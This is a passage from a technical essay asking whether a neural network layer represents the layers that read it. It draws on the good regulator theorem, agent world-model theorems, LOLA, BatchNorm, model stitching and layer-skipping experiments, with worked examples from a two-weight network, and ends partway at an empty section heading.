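A famous result in cybernetics seems to contradict this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to show that controlling something requires making a model of it. If a layer counts as a regulator of the next one, their theorem would require it to contain a model of that layer.

Their set-up has a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The system includes the bird's flight and the gun's dynamics, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call regulation successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, meaning that the outcomes vary as little as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest successful regulator follows a fixed mapping from events in the system to responses, so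 the same event always gets the same response.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, where the two lead to different outcomes. Giving the response with the more common outcome more often would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so this regulator isn't optimal. If several responses to an event lead to the same outcome, the regulator can always use one of them without raising the entropy. An optimal regulator can therefore map each event to a single response, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that does this a model of the system.

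This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would qualify. He adds that the proof shows that the best regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state, but not that it does so internally. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. Conant and Ashby themselves allow that some optimal regulators aren't models, but call these unnecessarily complex.

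Minimising the entropy of the outcomes also doesn't guarantee a low loss. In the example with $k$ and $x=1$, a layer that always sends zero always gets an output of zero. The outcomes have no entropy, so the layer is a perfect regulator by this criterion, although its loss is 0.5. A comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same objection with the example of a regulator that does nothing and lets the streets reliably fill with garbage. Wentworth replies that, for any bounded measure of success, one can define the outcome so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising that measure, but concedes that the original proof doesn't work with this definition.

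The theorem isn't useful when applied to a real pair of layers. If the "system" is the next layer's weights, it has only one state, so any mapping from it to a response is a constant. If the system is the next layer's activations, the proof fails because Conant and Ashby hold the probabilities of the system's events fixed while they vary the regulator's responses, but the next layer's activations depend on the message. If the system is the text, the theorem implies that the layer's output is a function of the text, which is true of any network without randomness. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, also doubt that the theorem is relevant to neural networks, because real settings are very unlikely to satisfy its premises.

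Li and colleagues count a network as containing a model of the world only if a simple function, such as a linear one, can recover the model from the activations and no equally simple function can recover it from the raw input. Their definition concerns the world that produces the data. If it is applied to a fixed reader, a probe can recover the reader's weights from any activations, because the weights are constant and the probe can output them regardless of its input. To test whether a layer represents the reader, an experiment must therefore measure something that varies, such as the reader's response to each input.

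Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. They consider an agent and an environment that act on each other in a loop, and a set of states the agent is supposed to stay in. Whenever the agent can stay in that set indefinitely from some starting state, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that it updates consistently. Within one forward pass, a layer acts on its reader in a loop in a looped transformer but not in an ordinary network. Even in a looped transformer, the theorem wouldn't establish an explicit model. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs are an interpretation an observer imposes, and that the model may be trivial.

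### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth's repair of the theorem gives conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives one input, stores some information from it, then receives a second input and acts. He requires that:

- the regulator acts optimally;
- information arrives in these two steps, so the regulator has to keep some of it;
- the regulator stores as little information as it can without acting worse;
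- the second input can pose many different problems, so that any two different beliefs about the system call for different actions in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states given the first input. The regulator would get some problem wrong if it stored less, and it stores only the minimum it needs.

In the $k$ example, let the first input reveal $k$ and the second reveal $x$, which is either 0 or 1. The best message is 0 if $x$ is 0 and $k$ if $x$ is 1. The second case alone is enough to require the regulator to store $k$. If the first input gives only a cue that is right 90% of the time, the regulator has to store the cue. If $k$ is always −1, the first input doesn't change its probabilities, so the regulator needs to store nothing about $k$. The theorem therefore agrees with the fixed-reader argument,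 since a layer that met all four conditions would store no information about a reader that never varies.

Transformers meet some of these conditions when the system is the world that the text describes. Predicting later tokens involves many different problems, and the stream has to carry information forward until those tokens arrive. But training only approximates optimal behaviour, and no term in the usual loss directly penalises stored information. Any resulting model would be about the subject of the text rather than the next layer.

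One can also apply the theorem to a network by treating the training data as the first input, the finished weights as the stored information and a new example as the second input. The discussion under Wentworth's post considers this version, and Wentworth comments that any application to a network requires care in choosing the system and the regulator. If the reader is the system, this version implies that the weights must store whatever facts about the reader affect the best message. The early weight in the two-weight network stored such facts even though no activation represented the reader.

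### Theorems about capable agents

Newer theorems show that an agent able to cope with many situations must have learned something about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. Someone then changes the environment in many ways, for example by altering the distribution of one variable. If the agent makes the best decision after every such change, then in almost all cases an observer can use its decisions to reconstruct the causal relationships, and their probabilities, among the variables that affect how well the decision turns out. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to the shortfall.

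The main theorems require that the decision doesn't affect the environment and that the measure of success is known and fixed. A layer's message affects the next layer's activations, and through them the loss, so it violates the first requirement if those activations are part of the environment. Counting the next layer as part of the measure of success would avoid this, but the theorems take that measure as given, so the result would be a model of whatever feeds into it. The theorems fit the example with a varying $k$ better, because $k$ is set independently of the message. To be robust in the theorems' sense, a layer would have to respond well when someone changed how often $k$ was −1. Ordinary networks don't face such a test within a forward pass, because the next layer doesn't change between inputs.

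Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue goals over several steps. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. The agent receives a goal as input, and on every goal with up to $n$ stages its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The theorem shows how an observer can use such an agent's choices to work out the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

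$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer does this by having the agent choose between two goals. One is for the action to produce a certain result at most $r$ times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to do so more than $r$ times. A capable agent chooses whichever is more likely. If the result has a probability of 0.7 and there are 100 attempts, the choice switches when $r$ is about 70, so an observer can estimate the probability by varying $r$. The bound becomes tighter as the agent handles longer goals. For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, it falls from about 0.24 to 0.07 as $n$ rises from 11 to 101. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely on some goals.

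A layer doesn't fit this description because it receives no goal as input, sends one message per forward pass, and is always trained on the same loss. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at single-step goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. A layer is more like that agent than like one planning a hundred steps ahead, though the two aren't identical.

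The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent has an explicit model. Richens and colleagues say it proves that the agent's policy (its mapping from situations to actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to environments they can't fully observe, but it too concerns what an observer can compute from the agent's behaviour.

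Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to internal representations. He proves several theorems about agents that only have to do well on average and may act randomly or see only part of their environment. In one theorem, about memory, two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets on what will happen next. If an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after the other, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them loses, on average over the two, at least 44% of the success rate it could have had. An agent that does better must have a memory that distinguishes the histories. A related result shows that when the same question has different best answers in different regimes, the agent's memory has to keep track of the regime wherever a change of regime would reverse a confident bet.

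This is close to the example in which the layer sees $k$. If an earlier observation revealed $k$ and the current one doesn't, the agent has to remember it. Nayebi stresses that tasks select only for the distinctions they test, and no theorem can show that an agent must represent a difference that never matters to its goals. A fixed reader has only one regime, so a layer's activations have no different regimes to separate.

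In a blog post also titled *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi goes further and argues that a good world model implies a good self-model, because predicting the next state requires predicting the effects of one's actions. Even if that is right, knowing what an action will do is different from knowing how the network chooses it. The probabilities that Richens and colleagues recover describe how the environment responds to each possible action, not which action the agent will take. A language model could predict the effects of its outputs very well without layer 10 representing how layer 11 reads it.

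### Conventions without expectations

Philosophers have studied a similar question about how words get their meanings. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis described a signalling game in which a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both players win if the act suits the state. With two states, two signals and two acts, there are two perfect conventions, and either works equally well as long as both players use the same one.

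Lewis explained such conventions by what the players expect of each other. Brian Skyrms later showed that much simpler processes can produce them. In one, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked with the signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls marked with the acts. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on the ball. After a win, both return their balls with an extra copy, which makes the same choice likelier next time. If the two states are equally likely, this process almost surely ends in a perfect convention, even though neither player's urns contain a description of the other player. With more states, or unequal probabilities, it can get stuck in a convention that transmits only part of the information.

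The two-weight network closely resembles this game. If the output should equal $x$, the early weight and the reader's weight can both be 1 or both be −1. Either convention works, and the starting weights determine which one training reaches. Backpropagation gives the early layer more information than a win or a loss, because the sensitivity gives the direction in which to change the message. But like the extra balls, this information only changes how the layer responds to future inputs.

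A sender can coordinate with a receiver without modeling it. But a sender that faced two receivers with opposite conventions would have to know which one was listening to choose the right convention, at least if both had to use the same signal. The earlier example with a varying $k$ is the same situation.

### Networks whose readers vary

Some network designs come closer to having a varying reader. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to one or a few of many expert networks, so different experts read different messages. But the router usually chooses by applying fixed weights to the token's vector. The router and experts together are then one fixed function of the message, so the fixed-reader argument still applies. An activation that makes the router choose expert 7 perfectly predicts that expert 7 will read the message, but only because it causes that choice.

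Some of these models also limit how many tokens an expert can process at once, and tokens over the limit skip the expert. Whether a token is skipped can depend on other tokens that the layer has no access to. In the example, $k$ is then either 1 or 0, and the layer has no access to its value. The message has no effect when $k$ is 0, so the best message is $x$, the same as if the expert were always available. Having $k$ as an input would help only if the layer could do the skipped expert's work itself.

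A network with early exits can stop computing partway up, so a layer's message may go either to the output or to further layers. If these readers needed opposite messages, a layer that could send only one number would have the same conflict as when $k$ is hidden. Training can usually remove the conflict by changing the readers, or by having them read different directions in the stream. If the exit depends on how confident the layer's own output looks, the message again determines which reader receives it.

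Looped transformers offer the best case for a layer to represent something about its reader, because the layer's message goes back into the loop on every round except the last, when it goes to the output. Suppose the loop runs twice, multiplies its input by the same weight $c$ each time, and should turn $x$ into $-x$. The output is $c^2x$, which can't have the opposite sign from $x$, so with $x=1$ the best choice is $c=0$ and the loss is 0.5. If the stream also contains a counter, the layer can multiply by 1 on the first round and by −1 on the second, and the loss falls to zero. The counter is an activation that indicates what will read the message next, and the layer uses it for that reason. Some designs supply a counter. The Universal Transformer, for example, adds to the stream a vector that encodes the current round.

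Training might still find a solution without a separate counter. If the stream holds two numbers, the same weights can rotate them by a quarter turn each round, which takes $(x,0)$ to $(0,x)$ and then to $(-x,0)$. The loss is zero, and an observer can tell which round has just finished by checking which number is nonzero.

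## A reader that changes during training

The fixed-reader argument applies to a finished network. During training, the next layer's weights change at every step, so a layer might benefit from preparing for the change, which the first section called anticipation. Backpropagation computes each layer's gradient as if the other layers will stay as they are, so it doesn't prepare for the change, even though gradient descent then updates every layer at once.

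### Two updates at once

In the two-weight network $\hat y = a\,w\,x$, let $x$ and $y$ be 1 and let both weights start at 0.5. The output is 0.25 and the gradient on each weight is −0.375. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves to 0.5375 and the output rises to 0.2889. If $\delta w$ and $\delta a$ are the changes in the two weights, the change in the output is

$$\underbrace{a\,\delta w}_{0.01875}+\underbrace{w\,\delta a}_{0.01875}+\underbrace{\delta w\,\delta a}_{0.0014}.$$

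Neither layer's gradient includes the last term, because each is computed with the other weight held fixed. This term grows with the square of the step size. With a step size of 2, the first two terms alone would bring the output to 1, the correct answer, but the last term raises it to 1.56.

Depth makes the problem worse. If one step raised each of 50 weights in a chain by 1%, the output would increase by 64%, whereas adding up the weights' separate effects would give only 50%.

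### Differentiating through the reader's update

To anticipate its reader, the early layer would need the gradient of the loss as it will be after the reader's next step. The reader's gradient depends on $w$, so its step does too, and a learning rule could differentiate through that step. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents such a rule, LOLA, for separate agents that each pursue their own reward. A LOLA agent improves the return it will get after the other agent has taken one more learning step, whereas an ordinary learner treats the other agents as a static part of its environment.

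Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move.

Applied to the two-weight network, with $\eta$ as the reader's step size, the rule moves $w$ in proportion to

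$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}+\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial a}=0.375+0.019=0.394 .$$

The second derivative is the rate at which the reader's gradient changes with $w$. Ordinary backpropagation computes only first derivatives, so it leaves this term out.

Foerster and colleagues distinguish LOLA, a method for influencing the other agent's next step, from methods that only predict that step and respond to it. The two approaches add the same term, to first order, between layers that share one loss. If the early layer simply used the reader's next weight, 0.5375, the result would be 0.393.

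*COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false if both use LOLA. If every layer used the rule, each would therefore predict steps that its readers no longer take. Even a correct prediction would change only the layer's weights and wouldn't be present in any activation.

An experiment with language models gives some idea of how much training loses when layers ignore each other's updates. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the Gauss-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose larger and better-directed steps. The full version updates all layers jointly. The layerwise version finds the best update for each layer while holding the others fixed, then combines these updates.

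In the two-weight network, the layerwise version would set each weight to 2, because 2 × 0.5 is 1, and the output would be 4. The full version accounts for both weights correcting the same error, so it would move each only to 1.25. It still ignores the product of the two changes, so the output would be 1.56. Both versions then search for a good point on the line from the current weights to the proposed ones. The best point is two thirds of the way along for the full version and one third for the layerwise version.

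Abreu and colleagues found something similar in models with 150 million parameters. The layerwise version needed smaller updates to remain stable, but it reached the target loss in 78 steps, compared with 54 for the full version and 292 for SOAP, a strong existing optimizer. Most of the improvement over SOAP therefore didn't require coordination between layers. These runs used batches of at least 120 million tokens, so the comparison may not hold for ordinary training.

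### What finite steps favour

Ordinary gradient descent does have a slight tendency to reduce interference between layers. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that gradient descent with step size $h$ approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

$$\tilde L = L+\frac{h}{4}\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

The extra term penalises large gradients. When both weights are 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the term is 0.007, compared with a loss of 0.281.

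With $x=1$, the squared gradient norm in this network is $\Delta^2(a^2+w^2)$, and the part of the output change that neither gradient accounts for is $h^2\Delta^2aw$. Since $2aw$ is never larger than $a^2+w^2$, reducing the gradient norm lowers the maximum size of this interaction. Finite steps therefore weakly favour weights whose simultaneous updates interfere less. Barrett and Dherin studied this same network and found that larger steps led to solutions with smaller weights, closer to the balanced solution in which both weights are 1. In image classifiers, they found that larger steps gave flatter solutions and better test accuracy, and that adding the penalty to the loss explicitly also improved accuracy.

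The penalty disappears wherever the gradient is zero, so the same weights still fit the data perfectly, but the penalty changes which of them training reaches. The formula assumes that every step uses the whole dataset. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a similar penalty for small batches, and *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) analyses Adam separately.

*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that this penalty measures how a finite step differs from continuous gradient flow. The early layer's gradient stays fixed during a finite step, whereas under gradient flow it would keep adjusting as the reader changed. The penalty therefore does not originate in anticipation, though it might look like a weak form of it.

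*Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that separates the effect of a weight's own movement from the effect of the other weights. For $w$ in the example, the reader's part of the correction is −0.009, whereas LOLA's extra term is +0.019. Because the signs are opposite, a finite step lags behind changes in the reader instead of adjusting for them in advance.

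Rosca and colleagues also tried training the two halves of a network in turns, so that each half received a gradient computed with the other's latest weights. They predicted from their theory that this would work worse than updating both at once, because with equal step sizes the modified loss for the upper half favours large gradients in the lower half. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, taking turns did produce larger gradients and less stable training.

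### The dispute over internal covariate shift

A reader must also adapt as the layers below it change. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, used the term internal covariate shift for the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers train. They argued that it slows training because each layer must keep readjusting. It can also push neurons with an S-shaped activation function into a range where the function's slope is almost zero, which weakens their gradients.

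Their remedy, BatchNorm, rescales each neuron's total to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over a small batch of examples, then applies a trained scale and shift. An image classifier with BatchNorm matched the original's accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues agreed that BatchNorm works but disputed the reason. They added random noise after the BatchNorm layers of an image classifier and changed the noise's mean and variance at every step. This made the inputs to the classifier's layers less stable than in a network without BatchNorm, yet the classifier trained much better than that network and almost as well as one with ordinary BatchNorm. Unstable input means and variances therefore can't be why networks without BatchNorm train slowly.

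They also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when all the earlier layers took their next step. In the two-weight network, the reader's gradient would change from −0.375 to −0.393. By this measure, BatchNorm often made the shift larger. In 25-layer linear networks without BatchNorm, the gradients hardly changed. With BatchNorm, the gradients before and after the step were almost uncorrelated, but these networks still trained far better.

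Santurkar and colleagues concluded that BatchNorm helps by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Early in training, gradients changed nearly two orders of magnitude less along the step in networks with BatchNorm than in networks without it.

Textbooks still disagree. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the original explanation seems invalid, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the two views complementary, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches the original explanation.

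These experiments changed a layer's inputs and kept its readers fixed, so they are only indirect evidence about readers that change. But for small steps, the effects of changing inputs and changing readers both depend on the same table of second derivatives between two layers. Multiplying it by the earlier layer's step gives the change in the later layer's gradient, and multiplying it by the later layer's step gives the change in the earlier layer's gradient. A network that tolerates one kind of change probably tolerates the other, unless its layers take steps of very different sizes. The results are less certain to carry over to current language models, because many of these use RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's inputs but, as *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes, doesn't centre them.

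### What reaches an early layer from distant readers

Even if an early layer's readers stayed the same, the gradient would limit how far the layer could adapt to them. Backpropagation multiplies the sensitivities by each layer's weights and slopes in turn. If each layer halved them, 20 layers would reduce them to about a millionth of their original size. *MSign* (2026) shows that gradients can also grow exponentially with depth when the Jacobians of successive layers (the matrices of derivatives of each layer's output with respect to its input) align.

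The residual stream helps by giving the gradient a path around each block, so a deep layer that changes the stream only slightly also has little effect on the gradients below it.

A layer in a looped transformer can lose some of its readers. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models with a learned gate that controls how many rounds the model runs before it answers. In some runs the gate learned early to stop after the first round, so the later rounds no longer received a gradient, and the model trained like an ordinary transformer. Marchenko and colleagues couldn't detect this from the loss, which looked the same as in a healthy run. A layer in such a model gets no training signal to produce anything a second round could use.

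A small gradient is less of a problem with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, than with plain gradient descent. But rescaling also enlarges the noise from estimating the gradient on a small batch. Suppose a distant reader contributes 0.01 to the average gradient on a weight, while the gradients on single examples typically differ from the average by 1. With a batch of 100 examples, the noise is about 0.1, ten times the reader's contribution. The two are equal only with a batch of 10,000. Training can average out the noise over many steps, but the reader changes during those steps.

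In language models, the gradient already loses much of its content when it passes back through the output matrix. A token's final vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the gradient must shrink from one entry per vocabulary token to one per dimension of the vector. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95–99% of the gradient's norm lies in directions that the matrix removes in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models.

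The part that passes through is about 14–31% as long as the original gradient, not 1–5%, because lengths in perpendicular directions combine by Pythagoras' theorem. This fits the cosine similarities of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that Godey and Artzi measured between that part and the original gradient.

To test whether the lost information matters, they trained 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in how many dimensions the output matrix could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions matched the final loss of the 32-dimension model with a sixteenth as much training.

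In another experiment, each text consisted of a single symbol repeated throughout. Transformers can represent this pattern with any vocabulary size, but a model with 576-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 131,072 did not learn it properly at any learning rate tested. The layers below had enough capacity to solve the task but didn't receive a good enough gradient to learn it.

The output matrix removes from the gradient any information about score errors that no small change to the final vector could correct while the matrix stays fixed. The remaining gradient is still exact for the current matrix. Training therefore adjusts the layers below to suit that matrix, without any information about corrections that would become possible if the matrix changed.

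## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or replaced

If training has fitted a layer closely to the layers that read its output, changing those later layers should greatly impair the network. Researchers have removed, reordered and replaced layers in trained networks, with results ranging from almost no loss of accuracy to complete failure.

### Retraining the upper layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer image classifier on half the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then froze the lower layers, reset the layers above them to random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same images. Accuracy did not fall when they froze only the first layer or the first two. It fell when they froze the first three to six layers, and fell most with four or five.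 Accuracy recovered when they let the lower layers keep training too.

Yosinski and colleagues attributed the drop in performance to co-adaptation, meaning that features in neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other during the original training in complex ways that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. The original upper layers had worked well with the same frozen features, so good weights existed, but gradient descent failed to find them. The experiment therefore measured how hard it is to train new upper layers on top of fixed lower ones, which doesn't tell us whether the lower layers represented anything about the original upper layers. The network also predates BatchNorm and residual connections, both of which make deep networks easier to train.

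### Joining two networks

In model stitching, the new reader was already trained as part of another network. A researcher takes the lower layers of one network and the upper layers of another, freezes both, and trains only a small connecting layer between them. The connecting layer is needed because two networks can compute the same features but store them in different neurons, and the new reader would then multiply each activation by the wrong weights.

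Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used linear connectors to join independently trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design. In a convolutional network, the connector applies the same linear map at every position in the image, so connecting two 64-channel layers takes only 4,096 weights, plus some for normalization. They joined the classifiers at every depth, and the error rose by no more than about 3 percentage points. The error was much higher when the lower layers were untrained, especially when the join was high in the network, so the connector wasn't solving the task by itself.

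The upper layers could even use better features than the ones they had trained with. Bansal and colleagues replaced the lower layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, and accuracy improved. In another experiment, they trained a network on 5,000 images, froze its first three and last three layers, and trained the middle layers on the full dataset. Even with those six layers fixed, the network came within 2 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained entirely on the full dataset.

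These results suggest that much of the match between a layer and its own reader is an arbitrary convention, like the choice between two positive and two negative weights in the two-weight network. A linear connector can translate between conventions. This is compatible with the co-adaptation result, since training a reader from scratch for a frozen layer may be hard even if separate training runs usually produce similar pairs of layers and readers.

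Later work casts doubt on how much stitching proves. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched networks to themselves. Each layer's best match should be itself, but when they trained the connector to maximise accuracy, this was true for only 64% of layers in a ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer (a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens). They argue that the connector finds unusual inputs that happen to make the reader give the right answer. When they instead trained the connector to reproduce the activations the reader normally receives, every layer's best match was itself.

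Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. If each cluster corresponds to one class, the connector only has to move each cluster to where the reader gives the right label. Successful stitching therefore doesn't show that two layers contain the same information. Reproducing the reader's usual activations is a stricter test, but *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that it can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the later layers ignore.

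The reader produces good outputs from translated features, better features and even clustered noise, so it doesn't require a precise input from one particular layer. But stitching can't rule out that a layer explicitly models its reader. If a layer contained a prediction of its own reader's response, that prediction would still be roughly right for another reader that had learned to do nearly the same thing.

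### Skipping layers in language models

Language models often keep working when their layers are removed or reordered, even without a connector. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews earlier experiments that showed this. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark found that skipping one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm, except near the beginning and end of the model. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the model got worse at mathematics.

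Skipping a layer is a weaker test of how well adjacent layers fit together than it may seem, because every layer reads from the residual stream. If an engineer removes layer 11 from a 50-layer model, 39 of the 40 later layers that read layer 10's output are still there.

Csordás and colleagues measured how the remaining readers respond. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten mathematical word problems, then ran it again with one layer skipped. If $c_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ normally adds to the stream and $\bar c_\ell$ is what it adds after the skip, the measure is

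$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell-\bar c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}.$$

The value is 0 if the later layer does what it did before. The final measure is the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that a dependence the model rarely uses would still show up.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers wrote much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet skipping a layer in the second half affected the model's output about as much. They conclude that these layers make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens, layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

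A layer in the second half would gain little from a model of the layer above it. If layer 61 writes almost the same thing whatever layer 60 writes, layer 60's output doesn't need to be adapted to layer 61's response. The effect of layer 60's own output on the scores matters more, and the fixed-reader argument applies to that effect.

Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of another, leaving everything in between unchanged, and found that some pairs of layers interacted strongly. These pairs weren't always close together. A layer may therefore have its strongest effect on one several layers above it, which would stay in place if the lower layer were swapped with its neighbour.

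They also looked for signs that the model builds answers in stages, with later layers combining results from earlier ones. If so, the model should use more layers on harder problems. They found no such trend on questions with different numbers of reasoning steps or on mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. They then trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. But small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use deeper layers for later steps, so transformers can learn to work in stages.

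### The curse of depth

Many later layers contribute little, which researchers call the curse of depth. Normalization and the residual stream help explain it. Each layer normalizes its input, so layer outputs start out about the same size at every depth, while the stream grows as layers add to it.

Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. The stream has length 2 after three layers and length 8 after 63. The fourth layer's output turns the stream by about 27 degrees, and the 64th layer's turns it by only about 7. Normalization removes the change in length and leaves only the change in direction, so a late layer changes the next layer's input only slightly. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages this.

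Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, tested whether the curse also affects protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They studied 26 models from seven families. Some learn to predict the next amino acid, while others learn to fill in hidden ones or, in diffusion models, to reconstruct a corrupted sequence. In most families, skipping early or middle layers changed later computation much more than skipping late ones, and the difference usually grew with model size. In the largest ESM2 model, which has 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them.

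Siji and colleagues also made predictions directly from each layer and compared them with 217 sets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. In ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters, the predictions were good by the middle layers and improved only slightly near the end. In ESM3, which learns from both the sequence and the structure of proteins, they hardly improved until after the first 60% of the layers. The representations of sequence and structure were very similar in those layers, so the early layers may mainly bring the two kinds of data into a common form.

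The curse of depth therefore isn't limited to language or next-token prediction. ESM3, the exception, shows that the layers with weak effects aren't always the late ones, and that the task influences which layers depend on each other.

### What layers produce only together

Even if models tolerate the loss of a layer, their layers may still depend on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measure this dependence directly. If layer $i$ adds $g_i(h)$ to a stream $h$, and a later layer $j$ then adds its own output, the part that needs both layers is

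$$U_{ij}(h)=g_j\big(h+g_i(h)\big)-g_j(h),$$

the difference that layer $i$ makes to what layer $j$ writes. For a larger group of layers, they run every subset of the group and combine the results with alternating signs. This cancels everything that a smaller subset can produce. They then divide the size of what is left by the size of what the last layer in the group actually writes.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 1 and each layer adds half of the current value. One layer gives 1.5 and two give 2.25. Layer $j$ adds 0.5 without layer $i$ and 0.75 with it, so $U_{ij}$ is 0.25 and the normalized value is one third. The normalized value falls to one ninth for three layers and to 0.004 for six.

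Kim and Lim applied the measure to groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven language models, at or near the start of training and again at the end:

| Model | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.11 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.19 → 0.74 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The value rose during training in every model and for every group size. Before training it shrank quickly as the groups grew, much as in the example, but after training it no longer did. A map of the values by depth in Pythia-410M showed that the strongest dependence developed among layers fairly early in the network. This agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the first half of the model has more influence on later computation.

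Kim and Lim tested whether the joint part matters by subtracting it from the stream and letting the model continue. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, this did more harm than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B, where the factors for groups of three were 1.8 and 1.05.

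A random vector is a weak control, though. Later layers respond strongly to some directions in the stream and hardly at all to others, and a random vector lies mostly in directions that no layer normally uses. Ordinary layer output scaled to the same length would have been a fairer control. The measure also relies on running layers without the ones before them, and Kim and Lim acknowledge that this gives the layers inputs they never had in training. For six layers, the measure combines 32 outputs of the last layer, so moderate irregularities in each could add up to a large total.

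They also removed blocks of layers. In Pythia-410M, which normally has a perplexity of 34.7, removing the four adjacent layers with the weakest joint computation raised perplexity to 156, while removing the four with the strongest raised it to about 16,000. In Amber-7B, which starts at 11.0, the same comparison gave 40.7 and 44.9. Removing some layers can therefore do much more damage than removing others, and a result for one part of a network may not hold for the rest.

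### Training with the layers in random order

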